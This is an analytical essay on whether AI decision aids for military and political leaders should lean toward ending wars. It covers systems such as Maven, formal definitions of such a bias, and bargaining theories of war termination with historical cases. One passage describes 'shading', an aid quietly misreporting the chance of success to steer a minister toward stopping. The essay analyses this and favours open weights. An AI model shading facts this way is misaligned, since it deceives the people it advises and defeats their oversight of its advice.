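# Should AI Decision Aids Favour Ending Wars over Winning Them?

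## Military decision aids and what a bias toward ending a war would be

A military decision aid is a computer system that gives assessments, options or recommendations to a person who makes the final decision. That person may be an officer choosing a target, a general planning a campaign or a minister deciding whether to accept a truce. Armed forces have used such systems for decades, mostly for narrow tasks such as forecasting the weather or estimating the effect of a weapon. Many of the newer ones contain a large language model ("model" for short), which is trained on large amounts of text and writes answers to prompts. A model will respond to nearly any question a user types, including whether a war is worth continuing.

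Governments fight wars to win something, and their advisers normally help them get it. Some people might still want an AI adviser to favour ending a war because of the harm wars do, while others might think this bias would betray the people the adviser serves. To assess either view, we have to know exactly what the bias would be, which depends on what these systems do.

### What a decision aid does

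A decision aid for a minister weighing a spring offensive can summarise three hundred field reports in two pages, forecast, for example, that the offensive has a 40% chance of taking the rail junction, list options (attack, hold the line, offer a truce), and recommend one of them. Most products do several of these at once. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, reviewed mainly American systems and found proposals ranging from mapping enemy units and summarising news coverage to drafting "courses of action", the military term for candidate plans. Some proposals also included estimating a plan's chance of success.

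Forecasting is the least reliable of these jobs. Probasco and colleagues point out that weather forecasts hold up for only a week or so, even though weather follows well-understood physical laws and scientists measure it constantly. Wars have neither advantage. Few models of tactics or operations have been adequately checked against reality, except those based on physics, and some uncertainty would remain with any amount of data, because the enemy has not yet decided what to do. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, but there is still no large set of well-measured wars to test them on. Any probability of success given to a minister is therefore unreliable, which matters later, when a small change in that number reverses the advice.

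Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, distinguish two ways in which AI could affect a government's decision to use force. One is automated self-defence, in which the machine works out a response and carries it out. The other is a decision-support system, or decision aid, which supplies predictions or recommendations but leaves the final decision to humans.

### What is in use in late 2026

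The most prominent example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir makes for the US military. It began in 2017 as a project to sort through drone footage. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), it now combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and intercepted communications into one picture, ranks targets, picks the unit best placed to strike and generates a course of action, including which munitions to use. In late 2024 Palantir added Claude, Anthropic's language model. Anthropic has since lost its military business because it refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and OpenAI and other companies have replaced it.

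The US air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, Operation Epic Fury, gave Maven its largest test so far. Pentagon officials quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) said the system had about 50,000 users in January and over 100,000 in September, and credited it with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. In October the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that in an earlier demonstration a team of 20 using Maven did targeting work that had needed 2,000 people in 2003. CSET's researchers suggest extending the same approach to ammunition resupply and to the 72-hour cycle in which planners build each day's air sorties.

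AI support for planning above the level of a single strike is coming. In its AI strategy of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, ordered a project called Agent Network to provide decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to hitting it. The department's announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes software agents that scan intelligence continuously and give commanders options within seconds. NATO has its own version of Maven. According to NATO (2026), it reached full technical capability on 22 June and is cleared for the alliance's classified network, where it can run models from Mistral, Meta and others.

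Military staff also use general-purpose chatbots. GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform that offers staff commercial models, had more than two million users in a single week, Graham reported in September (*GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, 2026). OpenAI had announced in February that its chatbot would join the platform (*Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026). The Pentagon approved it for unclassified work at the end of August, after months of security testing, according to Tucker (*The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026). Diplomats have similar tools. The US State Department's StateChat had over 62,000 users by June 2026, across 98% of the country's diplomatic posts, MeriTalk reports. The Technology Modernization Fund, the government fund that paid for the rollout, says its purpose is to relieve diplomats of writing and research (*How the State Department Is Putting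 Generative AI to Work*).

None of these uses involves a machine advising a government to make peace. The documented uses are mostly in targeting, logistics and paperwork, and user counts are a better measure of how many people have access to the tools than of how much they rely on them. The clearest cases of AI applied to ending a war come from outside the military. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, built a tool called Strategic Headwinds for the war in Ukraine. WBGO (2025), a US public radio station, reported that its makers trained a model on hundreds of peace treaties and on news articles about each side's position, and that it looks for areas of agreement that could lead to a ceasefire. On the Russian side, Vladimir Putin's envoy Kirill Dmitriev said in November 2026 that AI helps in preparing for negotiations. АПН's *Искусственный интеллект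 помогает формулировать российскую позицию в дипломатических переговорах* (2026), a Russian news report, describes him asking for a draft agreement and then asking how to make it reflect Russia's position more fully. The same model could serve both purposes, and whether it looks for common ground or for better terms for one side depends largely on what the user asks.

Running a war and judging whether to continue it are also less separate than the product descriptions suggest. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said at the conference Harper covered that the department had underestimated how long wars would last and now needs data to prepare for fights of 90, 120 or 180 days. A system that estimates what another 180 days of fighting would consume already gives a minister much of the case for or against stopping.

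Officials insist that people decide. CSET quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, as saying that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot. But the person who makes that decision may simply follow the computer's advice. In *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, a set of policy recommendations from an Australian research project, Erskine lists "automation bias" among the main hazards. This is the tendency to accept computer output without question, and it also makes people less likely to use and maintain their own judgement. If that tendency is strong, a bias in the advice will carry over into the decisions, and a commander with only seconds to read a list of options will struggle to notice it.

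### How a language model comes by its answers

A language model is first trained to predict text. A program gives the model a passage, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual word, and slightly adjusts billions of internal numbers to improve the prediction. After training on a large share of everything people have written, the model can plausibly continue almost any text, including a staff memo.

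Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of material. In fine-tuning on human feedback, people compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second model learns to predict their verdicts, and developers then train the first model to write answers that the second scores highly. If the raters tend to prefer cautious replies to questions about violence, the finished model will tend to give them. Developers also train models on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and computer code. The question of whether to accept a truce has no checkable answer, so a model's bias on it has to come from its original training text, its raters or its instructions.

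Operators often put those instructions in a system prompt, a standing text that comes before the user's question and that the user may never see. An operator might use it to tell the model to act as a staff officer, or always to include a diplomatic option. Answers also depend on temperature, a setting for how much chance enters the choice of each word. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely word and gives much the same answer every time. At higher settings, the same question can produce "continue" on one run and "stop" on the next, so researchers need many answers to judge whether the model leans either way.

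Erskine and Miller argue that because a model only predicts the next symbol, everything it produces is made up, though some of it happens to be true. This describes the first stage of training better than the finished model, which has also been trained to get checkable answers right. They are still right to worry that fluent prose looks like considered judgement whether or not the reasoning behind it is sound, and a recommendation about a war is hard to check.

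Much of the evidence about how models behave in conflicts comes from wargames, which are simulations where players act as commanders or governments and see the results of their decisions as a scenario unfolds. NATO's command for developing new methods of warfare uses wargames to prepare for uncertainty, not to make predictions, according to NATO's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In the command's experiments, language models have written scenarios, played both sides and advised human players. Researchers can also let models play every part, which allows hundreds of repetitions at little cost, but no lives are at stake in these simulated wars.

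### Fighting less, conceding and ending

People who argue about "peaceful" AI tend to confuse several different things. De-escalation is a fall in the intensity or scope of a conflict, with or without any concession. Accommodation is conceding something the other side wants. A ceasefire is an agreement to stop fighting that leaves the dispute unsettled, while a settlement is an agreement on the issues the war is about. Victory means one side gets its way by force, through the other's collapse or surrender. War termination is the end of a war, whether by victory, surrender, settlement or a lasting ceasefire.

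The Korean War shows that de-escalation and accommodation can come long before a ceasefire, and that a war can end without a settlement or a victory. Armistice talks opened in July 1951, and by the end of that year the fighting had de-escalated from great offensives to battles over hills and outposts. In November 1951 the Chinese and North Korean negotiators accommodated the other side by dropping their demand for a boundary on the 38th parallel and accepting the line where the armies stood. The war went on for another twenty months, largely because the two sides disagreed over what to do with prisoners who did not want to go home. The armistice of July 1953 was a ceasefire that has lasted, so the war ended, but neither side had won and no settlement of who should govern Korea followed.

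A model that chooses milder moves in a wargame shows a preference for de-escalation, but this does not establish that it favours ending wars. An adviser who wanted only to lower the intensity of the fighting could have been content with the Korea of 1952, when soldiers were still dying in a war with no end in sight. A large offensive that breaks the enemy's army is an escalation, yet it may bring the end closer than two years of restraint would. Making concessions is also different from ending a war, since a government can concede a great deal and still get no truce. Even a ceasefire and a settlement can take different amounts of time to reach. CSIS's *Machine Learning Meets War Termination* contrasts the calls for a swift ceasefire in Ukraine with the finding that peace talks tend to take longer than people expect at the outset.

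### The bias defined

Suppose a government must choose between fighting on for another season and stopping now. Let p be the chance that more fighting wins some further gain, V the value of that gain to the decision-maker, and C the expected cost of the fighting, measured in the same units as V. All three take stopping now as their starting point, so stopping scores zero. An unbiased aid advises fighting on if

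pV > C.

A biased aid applies a stiffer test. It advises fighting on only if

pV > (1 + λ)C,

where the bias weight λ (lambda) is the extra weight, as a fraction, that the aid puts on the costs of further fighting. With λ = 0 the two tests are the same. With λ = 0.5 every unit of cost counts as one and a half. A negative λ would discount the costs and give an aid biased toward fighting on.

In the example of the minister and the rail junction, suppose the junction is worth 100 to the minister, the offensive has a 40% chance of taking it, and the expected cost is 30. The expected gain is 0.4 × 100 = 40, which exceeds 30, so the unbiased aid recommends continuing. The aid with λ = 0.5 compares the same 40 with 1.5 × 30 = 45 and recommends stopping. Both aids report the same facts accurately, and their advice differs only because the second gives more weight to the cost.

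The aid can also reach the second answer by keeping the weights the same and reporting the chance of success as 25%. The expected gain then drops to 25, which is less than 30, so the aid recommends stopping. This is shading, which means changing reported facts or probabilities to steer a decision.

| Aid | p as reported | Expected gain, pV | Cost as weighted | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 0.40 | 40 | 30 | Continue |
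| Biased, λ = 0.5 | 0.40 | 40 | 45 | Stop |
| Shaded | 0.25 | 25 | 30 | Stop |

A bias in this sense changes the advice only in close cases. The unbiased aid recommends continuing if the chance of success is above C/V, here 30%, while the aid with λ = 0.5 requires more than 45%, so their advice differs only between those two thresholds. For the rail junction, any λ above one third would reverse the recommendation, since 30 × 4/3 = 40. A minister can therefore see that the fighting would have to matter over a third more than its stated cost before stopping became the better choice.

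The definition covers systematic tilts, which push the same way every time, and leaves out mistakes. Klare describes the US strike that hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. According to a preliminary military assessment, intelligence maps had failed to show that the building, once part of a military base, had long since become a school. Errors of that kind don't count as bias because they can push toward force in one case and away from it in the next.

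An open weight and a shaded probability can be impossible to tell apart from the final advice alone. An aid that always divides the true probability by 1.5 before reporting it will recommend "stop" and "continue" in exactly the same cases as an aid that reports the true probability and openly applies λ = 0.5, because dividing one side of the inequality by 1.5 has the same effect as multiplying the other by 1.5. But if the aid shows 40, 30 and a weight of 1.5, a minister who disagrees with the weight can remove it and see at once that the answer becomes "continue", whereas a minister who sees only "25%" cannot. A general may also use the shaded probability to decide whether to reinforce the sector, and a negotiator may ask for less because the army's prospects look worse than they are.

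### Four places where a tilt can sit

A bias toward ending a war can enter a decision aid in four places, whether by design or by an accident of training: the facts, the weights, the list of options and the default.

A decision aid can bias its reader without stating anything false. It has to choose what to include when it condenses three hundred reports into two pages, and a summary that always includes the casualty figures but seldom the enemy's fuel shortage will push its reader toward ending the war. Small Wars Journal (2026) makes the general point about the Pentagon's networks, where AI systems increasingly determine which data count and how options reach commanders. The choice of training material can introduce the same bias unintentionally. A tool like Strategic Headwinds, trained on hundreds of peace treaties, has learned from wars in which the parties came to terms, so it may make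 terms look easier to reach than they are.

An aid can tilt a decision by leaving out options. Suppose the enemy would accept a truce worth 15 to the minister, again measured against stopping today, while the offensive is worth 40 − 30 = 10. An aid that lists the truce will recommend it. If it lists only "attack" and "halt", it will recommend the attack, even with the same honest probabilities and the same weights. (Whether such truces are usually available is a central question of the bargaining model of war, which treats fighting as an inefficient way of reaching terms.) The courses of action that Maven generates for strike units consist of attack routes, munitions and the like. This is appropriate for a targeting tool, but presenting the same menu to a cabinet as the full range of choices would strongly tilt the decision toward fighting. An aid can also tilt a decision toward ending the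 war by offering three varieties of ceasefire and no plan for winning.

The default is what the aid advises when the evidence is inconclusive, and it determines whether fighting or stopping carries the burden of proof. Suppose the analysts can say only that the offensive's chance of success is between 20% and 50%, so its expected gain is between 20 and 50, against losses of 30. Two aids with the same facts, weights and options can then give opposite advice. If the burden is on fighting, the aid recommends fighting only if even the lowest expected gain exceeds the losses, so it advises stopping. If the burden is on stopping, the aid recommends stopping only if even the highest expected gain falls short of the losses, so it advises continuing.

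A cautious default and a bias weight can both favour stopping, but the default matters less as intelligence improves, while the weight still applies. If new reports narrow the range to between 38% and 42%, every value in it gives an expected gain above 30, so both defaults produce the same advice, to continue. With λ = 0.5, the advice is still to stop, since even 42 is less than 45. Someone who worries that governments continue wars out of ignorance would therefore want the default. The bias weight addresses the concern that governments count the costs of war too lightly even when they know them.

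None of these four places is labelled in a language model. A system prompt that asks for a diplomatic option every time affects the list of options, and one that says to recommend a halt when in doubt sets the default. Fine-tuning on human feedback could change any of the four, or several together, and the developers might not know which.

### Unbiased compared with what

The inequality pV > C is maths, but a person has to supply V, and the number depends on that person's plans. A rail junction might be worth 100 to a minister who wants to cut off an enemy army, and perhaps 20 to one who expects to give it back at the peace conference. Claims that machines are neutral are still common in this field. Probasco and colleagues reproduce a Russian prediction that AI will bring "near-absolute impartiality in political and military decisions". The Department of War's January strategy made "model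 objectivity" a main criterion for buying AI. WBGO's report on AI and peace talks includes the remark that a model has no values and just does maths.

"Unbiased" therefore means nothing until we specify whose weights we are using. Suppose the losses of 30 include only the minister's own soldiers and money, and that counting the enemy's civilians as well would raise them to 50. An aid that counts those civilians will recommend stopping, since 40 is less than 50. By the minister's weights, the aid has a bias of two thirds toward stopping, because it counts losses of 50 instead of 30. Someone who values all lives equally would call the aid unbiased and the minister biased toward fighting, and arithmetic can't settle which of them is right.

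Here, a decision aid is biased toward ending a war if it systematically favours stopping in cases where an adviser using the decision-maker's own weights would favour fighting on. One can at least try to check for this bias by asking the minister for V and C before the aid gives its advice. The definition does not imply that the minister's weights are good ones, and it is harder to apply where no single decision-maker exists. NATO, for example, has been developing a political-military aid that compares incoming information with a structured model of the alliance's priorities and flags risks to NATO's interests. The thirty-two member governments share those interests to different degrees, so each could find the same advice biased against its own interests.

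An aid's factual estimates need a different standard. Its probabilities should be checked against the record, so that offensives given a 40% chance succeed about 40% of the time. The judgment of the staff whom the aid assists is a poor standard because it may itself be biased. Suppose an attack is worthwhile only if its chance of success exceeds 30%, and staff officers habitually report a 50% chance for offensives that succeed one time in four. An aid that correctly reports 25% will recommend stopping where the staff recommend attacking, and officers will think it is biased toward ending the war even though its estimate is accurate.

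The test pV > C also sets a reference point that is easy to overlook, because it scores stopping at zero. If a truce today would probably collapse into a worse war next year, stopping should score below zero. Suppose the expected loss from that collapse is 15, and fighting on now would avoid it. With a true p of 0.25, the offensive scores 25 − 30 = −5 and stopping scores −15, so the better advice by the minister's own weights is to fight on. An aid that left next year's war out of the calculation would be biased toward ending this one even with λ set at zero.

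## Why wars end

The test pV > C describes a choice by one government, but most wars end because two governments agree to stop. Political scientists study that joint choice with the bargaining model of war, which treats fighting as a costly way of dividing something both sides want. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) gave the model its best-known form to explain why wars start. Later work, reviewed in *Exploring the Bargaining Model of War* (Reiter 2003), treats the start, conduct and end of a war as one long bargaining process. On any day the two sides could stop and divide what they are fighting over.

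In the model, there is nearly always a deal that both sides would prefer to more fighting. An adviser needs to know what keeps them from reaching it, because pushing them to stop helps with some obstacles and does nothing about others.

### The deals that both sides prefer to war

Two countries, A and B, dispute a territory with a total value of 1. A peaceful split gives A a share x and B the remaining 1 − x. If they fight to the finish, A wins the whole territory with probability p, and B wins it with probability 1 − p. Fighting harms A by an amount cA and B by an amount cB. Both amounts are in the same units as the territory, so cA = 0.10 means that A would give up a tenth of the territory to avoid the war. A low cA can therefore mean that the war does A little harm, or that the harm is terrible but A values the territory enormously.

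By fighting, A can expect p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − cA, or p − cA. It does better from any split in which x is larger than that. B can expect 1 − p − cB, so it does better from any split in which 1 − x is larger than 1 − p − cB, which is the same as saying that x is smaller than p + cB. Both sides prefer peace whenever

p − cA < x < p + cB.

This interval is the bargaining range. Its width is cA + cB, the sum of the two sides' costs, so it exists whenever war costs anything.

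Suppose A has a 60% chance of winning, with cA = 0.10 and cB = 0.15. War is worth 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50 to A and 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.25 to B. Any split that gives A between 0.50 and 0.75 of the territory leaves both better off than war. If A gets 0.60, for instance, each side has the share it could expect from fighting, but A avoids losing 0.10 and B avoids losing 0.15.

Leaving such a split off the list of options can change the advice, as with the rail junction. If A holds 0.40 of the territory today, fighting on beats stopping at the present line, but a truce at 0.55 beats both.

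The result depends on three assumptions. A true probability of victory must exist, even if nobody knows it. Neither side can be so fond of gambling that it prefers a coin toss for the whole prize to a guaranteed half of it. And the two sides must be able to divide the prize. Fearon thinks this last assumption fails less often than people suppose, because governments can usually add money or other concessions to even out a settlement. The United States bought Alaska from Russia, and as late as 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it.

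Powell argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that two sides could make a deal even over a prize they cannot divide. If A had a 60% chance of winning a war with B over a holy city, they could draw lots for it instead, with 60 tickets for A and 40 for B. Each would have the same chance of getting the city as in a war, without the death and destruction. But whoever lost the draw could still start the war, so the real obstacle is that neither side can be sure the other will keep its word.

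### Disagreement about who is winning

Now suppose A and B disagree about A's chance of winning, with A putting it at 0.80 and B at 0.50. A will refuse anything below 0.70 and B will concede at most 0.65, so no split satisfies both, even though their costs have not changed. In general, no deal is possible when A's estimate exceeds B's by more than the combined costs of war, here 0.25.

Then A attacks, does worse than it expected, and cuts its estimate to 0.70. B had expected this result, so its estimate stays at 0.50. A will now accept 0.60, so a deal is possible again.

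| Estimates of A's chance of winning | Least A will accept | Most B will concede | Splits both prefer to war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 to 0.75 |
| A says 0.80, B says 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.65 | None |
| A says 0.70, B says 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.60 to 0.65 |

In the last row, A still believes that it would probably win. The main point of *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* (Slantchev, 2003) is that a side can agree to end a war without believing it is beaten. The two sides only need estimates close enough for some deal to look better to both than fighting. In Slantchev's model, they take turns making offers and fight a battle after each rejected offer. One side knows its true strength, and the other has to infer it from the offers, which may be bluffs, and from the battles, which nobody can fake. Once they have little left to learn from fighting,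 they settle.

Fearon argues that the two sides can't just tell each other what they know instead of fighting, because each has a reason to lie. A government that exaggerates its strength may get better terms, so its enemy discounts whatever it says. Sometimes telling the truth would also be dangerous. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about the Russian forces in the region, and most historians think Japan would have accepted a compromise. But the Russians would not have believed Japan's claims about the quality of its army, and explaining how it planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

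Slantchev's account of learning is simpler than most wars. In a 2006 correction, Slantchev reported a mistake in how one of the paper's proofs calculates the less informed side's beliefs. *Does the Principle of Convergence Really Hold?* (Langlois and Langlois, 2011) challenges the account more fundamentally by letting the two sides make offers whenever they like instead of in turns. In this model, the rivals hold to extreme demands through much of the war, each hoping that the other will give in, even though their uncertainty is steadily falling. Learning may be necessary for a settlement in such a war, but it does not produce one quickly.

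Misjudgement also seems a poor explanation for very long wars. Powell points out that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, and after that long the fighters usually know a good deal about each other. Better knowledge can even lead to war. British leaders spent much of the 1930s unsure how much Hitler wanted, and made concessions in the hope that each would be enough. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in 1939, they became surer of what he wanted and decided they would rather fight than concede it.

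Where overconfidence is the obstacle to peace, accurate forecasts are the most useful thing an aid can offer. It can show A that offensives like the one A is planning have succeeded less often than its generals think, and prompt A to specify in advance which results would show that the estimate was wrong. If B is the overconfident side, A needs a way to show its strength that B will believe. An aid that pushes A to stop fighting makes A demand less, which may be enough to close the gap between the two sides' demands, but it doesn't correct A's forecast, and if B is overconfident, A accepts worse terms because of B's mistake.

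A push towards ending wars may also make the aid's forecasts less persuasive. *Logics of War* (Weisiger, 2013), a study of why some wars grow so destructive, cites the political scientist Andrew Kydd's finding that a mediator who carries information between enemies can be believed when it brings bad news to the side it favours. By contrast, a minister who knows that an aid favours stopping has reason to doubt its gloomy forecasts, because they are what such an aid would be expected to produce.

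Weisiger found that, among wars not driven by mistrust of future promises, more intense wars tend to end sooner, probably because heavy fighting corrects false hopes faster. Advice to lower the intensity could therefore save lives each week but prolong the war. Which effect is larger will vary between wars, so a decision aid should estimate both.

### A deal that would not hold

Now suppose A and B agree about everything. A's chance of winning is 0.60 this year, but both know B will finish training a new army next year, which will permanently lower A's chance to 0.30. The costs of war are the same as before.

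Next year's bargaining range will run from 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 to 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.45. B could promise today to let A keep 0.55 of the territory permanently. Both would prefer that to war now, which is worth only 0.50 to A and 0.25 to B. But once its new army is ready, B will have no reason to concede more than 0.45, and A knows it. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one cannot be trusted to keep it.

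B can try to make up for the future by being generous now. The most it can do is to hand A the whole territory for this year, worth 1, followed by 0.45 in every later year. If fighting now secures A an average of 0.50 a year, including the lasting damage, A compares 0.50 with

w × 1 + (1 − w) × 0.45,

where w is the weight A puts on this year compared with the whole future. The two are equal when w is one eleventh, or about 9%. If this year counts for less than that, A fights. A government that thinks in decades would do so, and one that expects to fall by Christmas would take the deal.

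In Fearon's own version, A is rising and B is declining, but the reasoning is the same. The declining side fights because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, whether or not it expects an attack. In Powell's more general result, when the future matters enough, war follows if power shifts in one step by more than the two sides would save by avoiding war. In the example, the shift is 0.30 and the saving is 0.25. The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. If A's chance fell by 0.05 a year for six years, it would end up just as low, but B could still offer enough at each step to make peace worthwhile.

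By Weisiger's count, the median war between states over the past two centuries lasted about four months, but the tenth of wars that were both long and intense caused 86% of the battle deaths. Weisiger argues that commitment problems drove the worst wars. The statistical evidence for this is indirect. Nobody can measure what governments in 1864 or 1914 expected of the future, so the study uses changes in relative power before each war as a stand-in. Wars that followed larger changes tended to be deadlier and harder to settle.

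It is less clear how such a war ends without a conquest, since losing lives and money does not make B more honest. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, count 67 of 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 that stopped short of total military victory, and argue that an explanation of war has to cover these endings too. In their model, each side would gain by a surprise attack, and neither can deter one by threatening a long war, because everyone knows that both would want to settle as soon as they could. So they fight. Each battle destroys some of what a successful attacker could capture. Eventually so little is left to gain that each side can trust the other not to attack, and peace holds. By then both may be worse off than if they had given up the whole prize at the start.

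To shorten a war like this, an adviser has to find a way to make the promise believable or make it matter less. Weisiger suggests defensive alliances that protect the declining side. A treaty that slowed B's rearmament could also work, as could foreign troops along the line if A expected them to stay. If A were guaranteed to keep 0.55, it would have no reason to fight on.

Urging A to stop supplies none of this. It may still end the war, because an aid that gives extra weight to the costs of fighting will recommend that A accept a smaller share, though B may learn to exploit that. But A would then be accepting its decline, and could be left with as little as 0.20 next year. Whether that is better than the war depends on how one values the lives saved against the territory lost, and on whether B would stop there. The aid should at least show the minister this choice.

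### Unconditional surrender in 1943

In January 1943, at the Casablanca conference, Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill announced that they would accept only the unconditional surrender of Germany, Italy and Japan. This is hard to explain with the bargaining model. Conquering Germany was going to kill an enormous number of people on all sides, so there should have been a wide range of terms that every side preferred to conquest, but the Allies declined to look for any.

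Weisiger compares possible reasons for the Allied demand for unconditional surrender. Optimism does not explain it well. A confident government asks for more, but optimism alone would lead it to rule out every deal only if it expected a nearly certain victory with few losses. In early 1943 Germany still held territory from the Atlantic almost to the Caspian, and Allied leaders knew how hard the fighting would be. They also do not seem to have prolonged the war for their own benefit against their people's wishes. Roosevelt and Churchill both warned the public against expecting an easy victory, and more than half of respondents in American polls consistently opposed even discussing peace with a government run by the German army.

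Shifting power doesn't explain this case any better. The Allies did not expect Germany to grow stronger. American production was rising and the German army was about to lose at Stalingrad, so if anything the Allies could expect better terms by waiting. In the example's terms, their p was increasing.

They had no confidence that Hitler would keep an agreement. Weisiger calls this a dispositional commitment problem. One side believes that its enemy is aggressive by nature and will not be deterred by the costs of war, so it expects the enemy to use any truce to choose when to attack next. Fearon (2007), in *Fighting rather than Bargaining*, reads the case the same way. Both Lord Halifax, the British foreign secretary, and Roosevelt had once hoped to satisfy Hitler with concessions, but they changed their minds after the Munich agreement of 1938 and what followed it.

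Differences between cases are better evidence that distrust prevents negotiation than governments' own statements, because any government that refuses to negotiate will say it does not trust the enemy. The Allies gave Italy more flexible terms than Germany, and let Finland negotiate. Roosevelt, who had come to blame German society as a whole, saw no point in talking to any German government. Churchill put more of the blame on Hitler, the Nazis and Prussia, and did not want to rule out talks with a Germany under the control of its army. Their willingness to negotiate followed their beliefs about who could be trusted, as we should expect if distrust was the obstacle.

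Alliance politics also played a part. The western Allies had again postponed a major landing in France, and the announcement helped reassure Stalin that they would not make a separate peace. This concern explains the timing of the announcement better than the policy itself, because in September 1941, three months before the United States entered the war, the heads of its army and navy had already told Roosevelt that the first major objective should be Germany's complete military defeat.

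The case therefore supports only the version of the commitment account that is about the enemy's character. Weisiger notes that a deal at Germany's pre-war frontiers could have saved millions of people who died in the last two years of the war, although Hitler would almost certainly have refused it. Such a deal would also have left the Nazi state in power, free to rearm and to go on killing the people under its rule, and an aid that scored stopping at zero would not have counted those harms.

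Distrust can be mistaken, though. In the 1860s Paraguay's president, Francisco Solano López, attacked Brazil and Argentina because he feared they would divide his country between them. Brazil took the attack as proof that López was wicked and refused to negotiate with him, even after defeats had made him more willing to talk. The war probably killed more than half of Paraguay's people. Brazil could have abolished Paraguay afterwards but did not, which suggests to Weisiger that López had misjudged Brazil's intentions and Brazil had misjudged his motives. In a war like that, an adviser could help most by asking what the enemy fears.

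### Long wars that end in settlements

If mistrust keeps long wars going, they should end in conquest or when an outside power enforces the terms. Fearon objects that they often end in negotiated settlements instead, as the conflict in Northern Ireland did. The two sides also often seem to have learned something from the fighting that made the settlement possible, which a pure commitment problem can't explain.

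Fearon's solution combines the two explanations. In his model, a government is fighting rebels who are either strong, and can never be defeated, or weak, and might be defeated in any round of fighting. Only the rebels know which they are. The government would like to make a modest offer that only weak rebels would accept. But accepting would reveal that they were weak, and the government would then cut the offer. Weak rebels expect this, so they refuse. An offer big enough to persuade them would also attract strong rebels, who could take what they were given and go back to war.

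The government learns nothing from offers, so it learns by fighting. At first it makes only proposals that it knows the rebels will reject. The longer the rebels survive, the surer it becomes that they are strong, until it offers terms that they would accept whether they were strong or weak. Both sides are calculating throughout, although the war looks like years of pointless stubbornness followed by a sudden turn to reason.

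This changes the advice. Telling the rebels to compromise will not help if the first concession invites a demand for a second. The government has to find a way to tie its own hands, for example by lodging its offer with a foreign guarantor who would punish it for going back on the terms. Fearon shows that the problem would disappear if the government could commit itself to its first offer. A push to stop could even do harm if it led weak rebels to reveal themselves before any such protection existed. (How often wartime talks succeed in practice is a separate question, and the data on it are mixed.)

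### Leaders with their own reasons to fight

The bargaining model treats a country as if it were one person, but the leader who decides whether to end a war may face very different consequences than the people who fight it. Hein Goemans's theory of how wars end, in *War and Punishment* (2000), is based on this difference.

Goemans argues that a leader's likely fate after a defeat depends on the kind of regime. A democratic leader who loses a war moderately badly will probably lose office but face no further punishment. A dictator with a strong enough police force may survive a moderate defeat. Leaders in between are in the most danger, because they repress too little to be safe from their opponents and share power with too few people to be forgiven. They can expect prison, exile or death after a moderate defeat as well as a disastrous one, so once they realise they are losing, they have a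 strong reason to gamble on a late victory rather than accept a moderate loss.

Suppose a settlement now would leave the country 20 units worse off. Fighting on has a 10% chance of a victory that leaves it 50 units better off and a 90% chance of a collapse that leaves it 100 units worse off. The expected result of fighting on is 0.1 × 50 − 0.9 × 100 = −85, which is far worse than −20. But if the leader will go to prison after either a settlement or a collapse, only victory would prevent that, so the leader has a reason to fight on for the 10% chance of winning.

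Goemans's main case is Germany in the First World War. He argues that its leaders increased their war aims as their prospects worsened because only large gains could have satisfied the people at home who would otherwise have turned on them. In 1917 they gambled on unrestricted submarine warfare, which helped to bring the United States into the war. Weisiger uses the same decision to illustrate the risks a country will take when it fears decline, so the decision cannot show which explanation is right. In a wider statistical comparison, Weisiger found no evidence that partly democratic governments are especially hard to settle with when they are losing. Goemans's explanation may well hold for particular wars without being a general rule about such governments.

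A war may end when someone else replaces a leader who stands in the way of peace. Argentina's military rulers invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, partly to strengthen their hold on power, and could not then give up the claim to the islands without losing power. After the garrison at Stanley surrendered, the public and much of the armed forces turned against them, and they could neither carry on the war nor stay in office. In Korea, Stalin's death in March 1953 changed the leadership of the Soviet Union, the main backer of the Chinese and North Koreans. Later that month, China proposed that a neutral state take the prisoners who refused to go home, which opened the way to agreement on the issue that had held up the armistice. Historians still argue about how much Stalin's death mattered compared with exhaustion and American pressure.

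An unbiased aid, as defined earlier, applies the decision-maker's own weights, so for such a leader it would favour the gamble. A bias weight might not help, because it multiplies the losses the decision-maker already counts. If the leader gives soldiers' deaths almost no weight, multiplying that weight by one and a half still leaves it close to zero.

Two other kinds of advice have a better chance of working. One is to make defeat safer for the leader, with an amnesty or a comfortable exile, however unjust the war's victims may find that. The other is to inform those who can overrule or replace the leader. Weisiger points out that public negotiations can be a mistake when the two sides are unsure of each other's strength, because both will posture, but can help when a leader is dragging out the war, because the public learns what terms it could have had. France's war with Turkey after 1918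 lasted as long as it did partly because the colonial faction running it kept it out of the newspapers, and it ended after the legislature cut its funding. An honest estimate of −85 against −20 would have little effect on a leader facing prison, but it might persuade a cabinet or a parliament that is allowed to see it.

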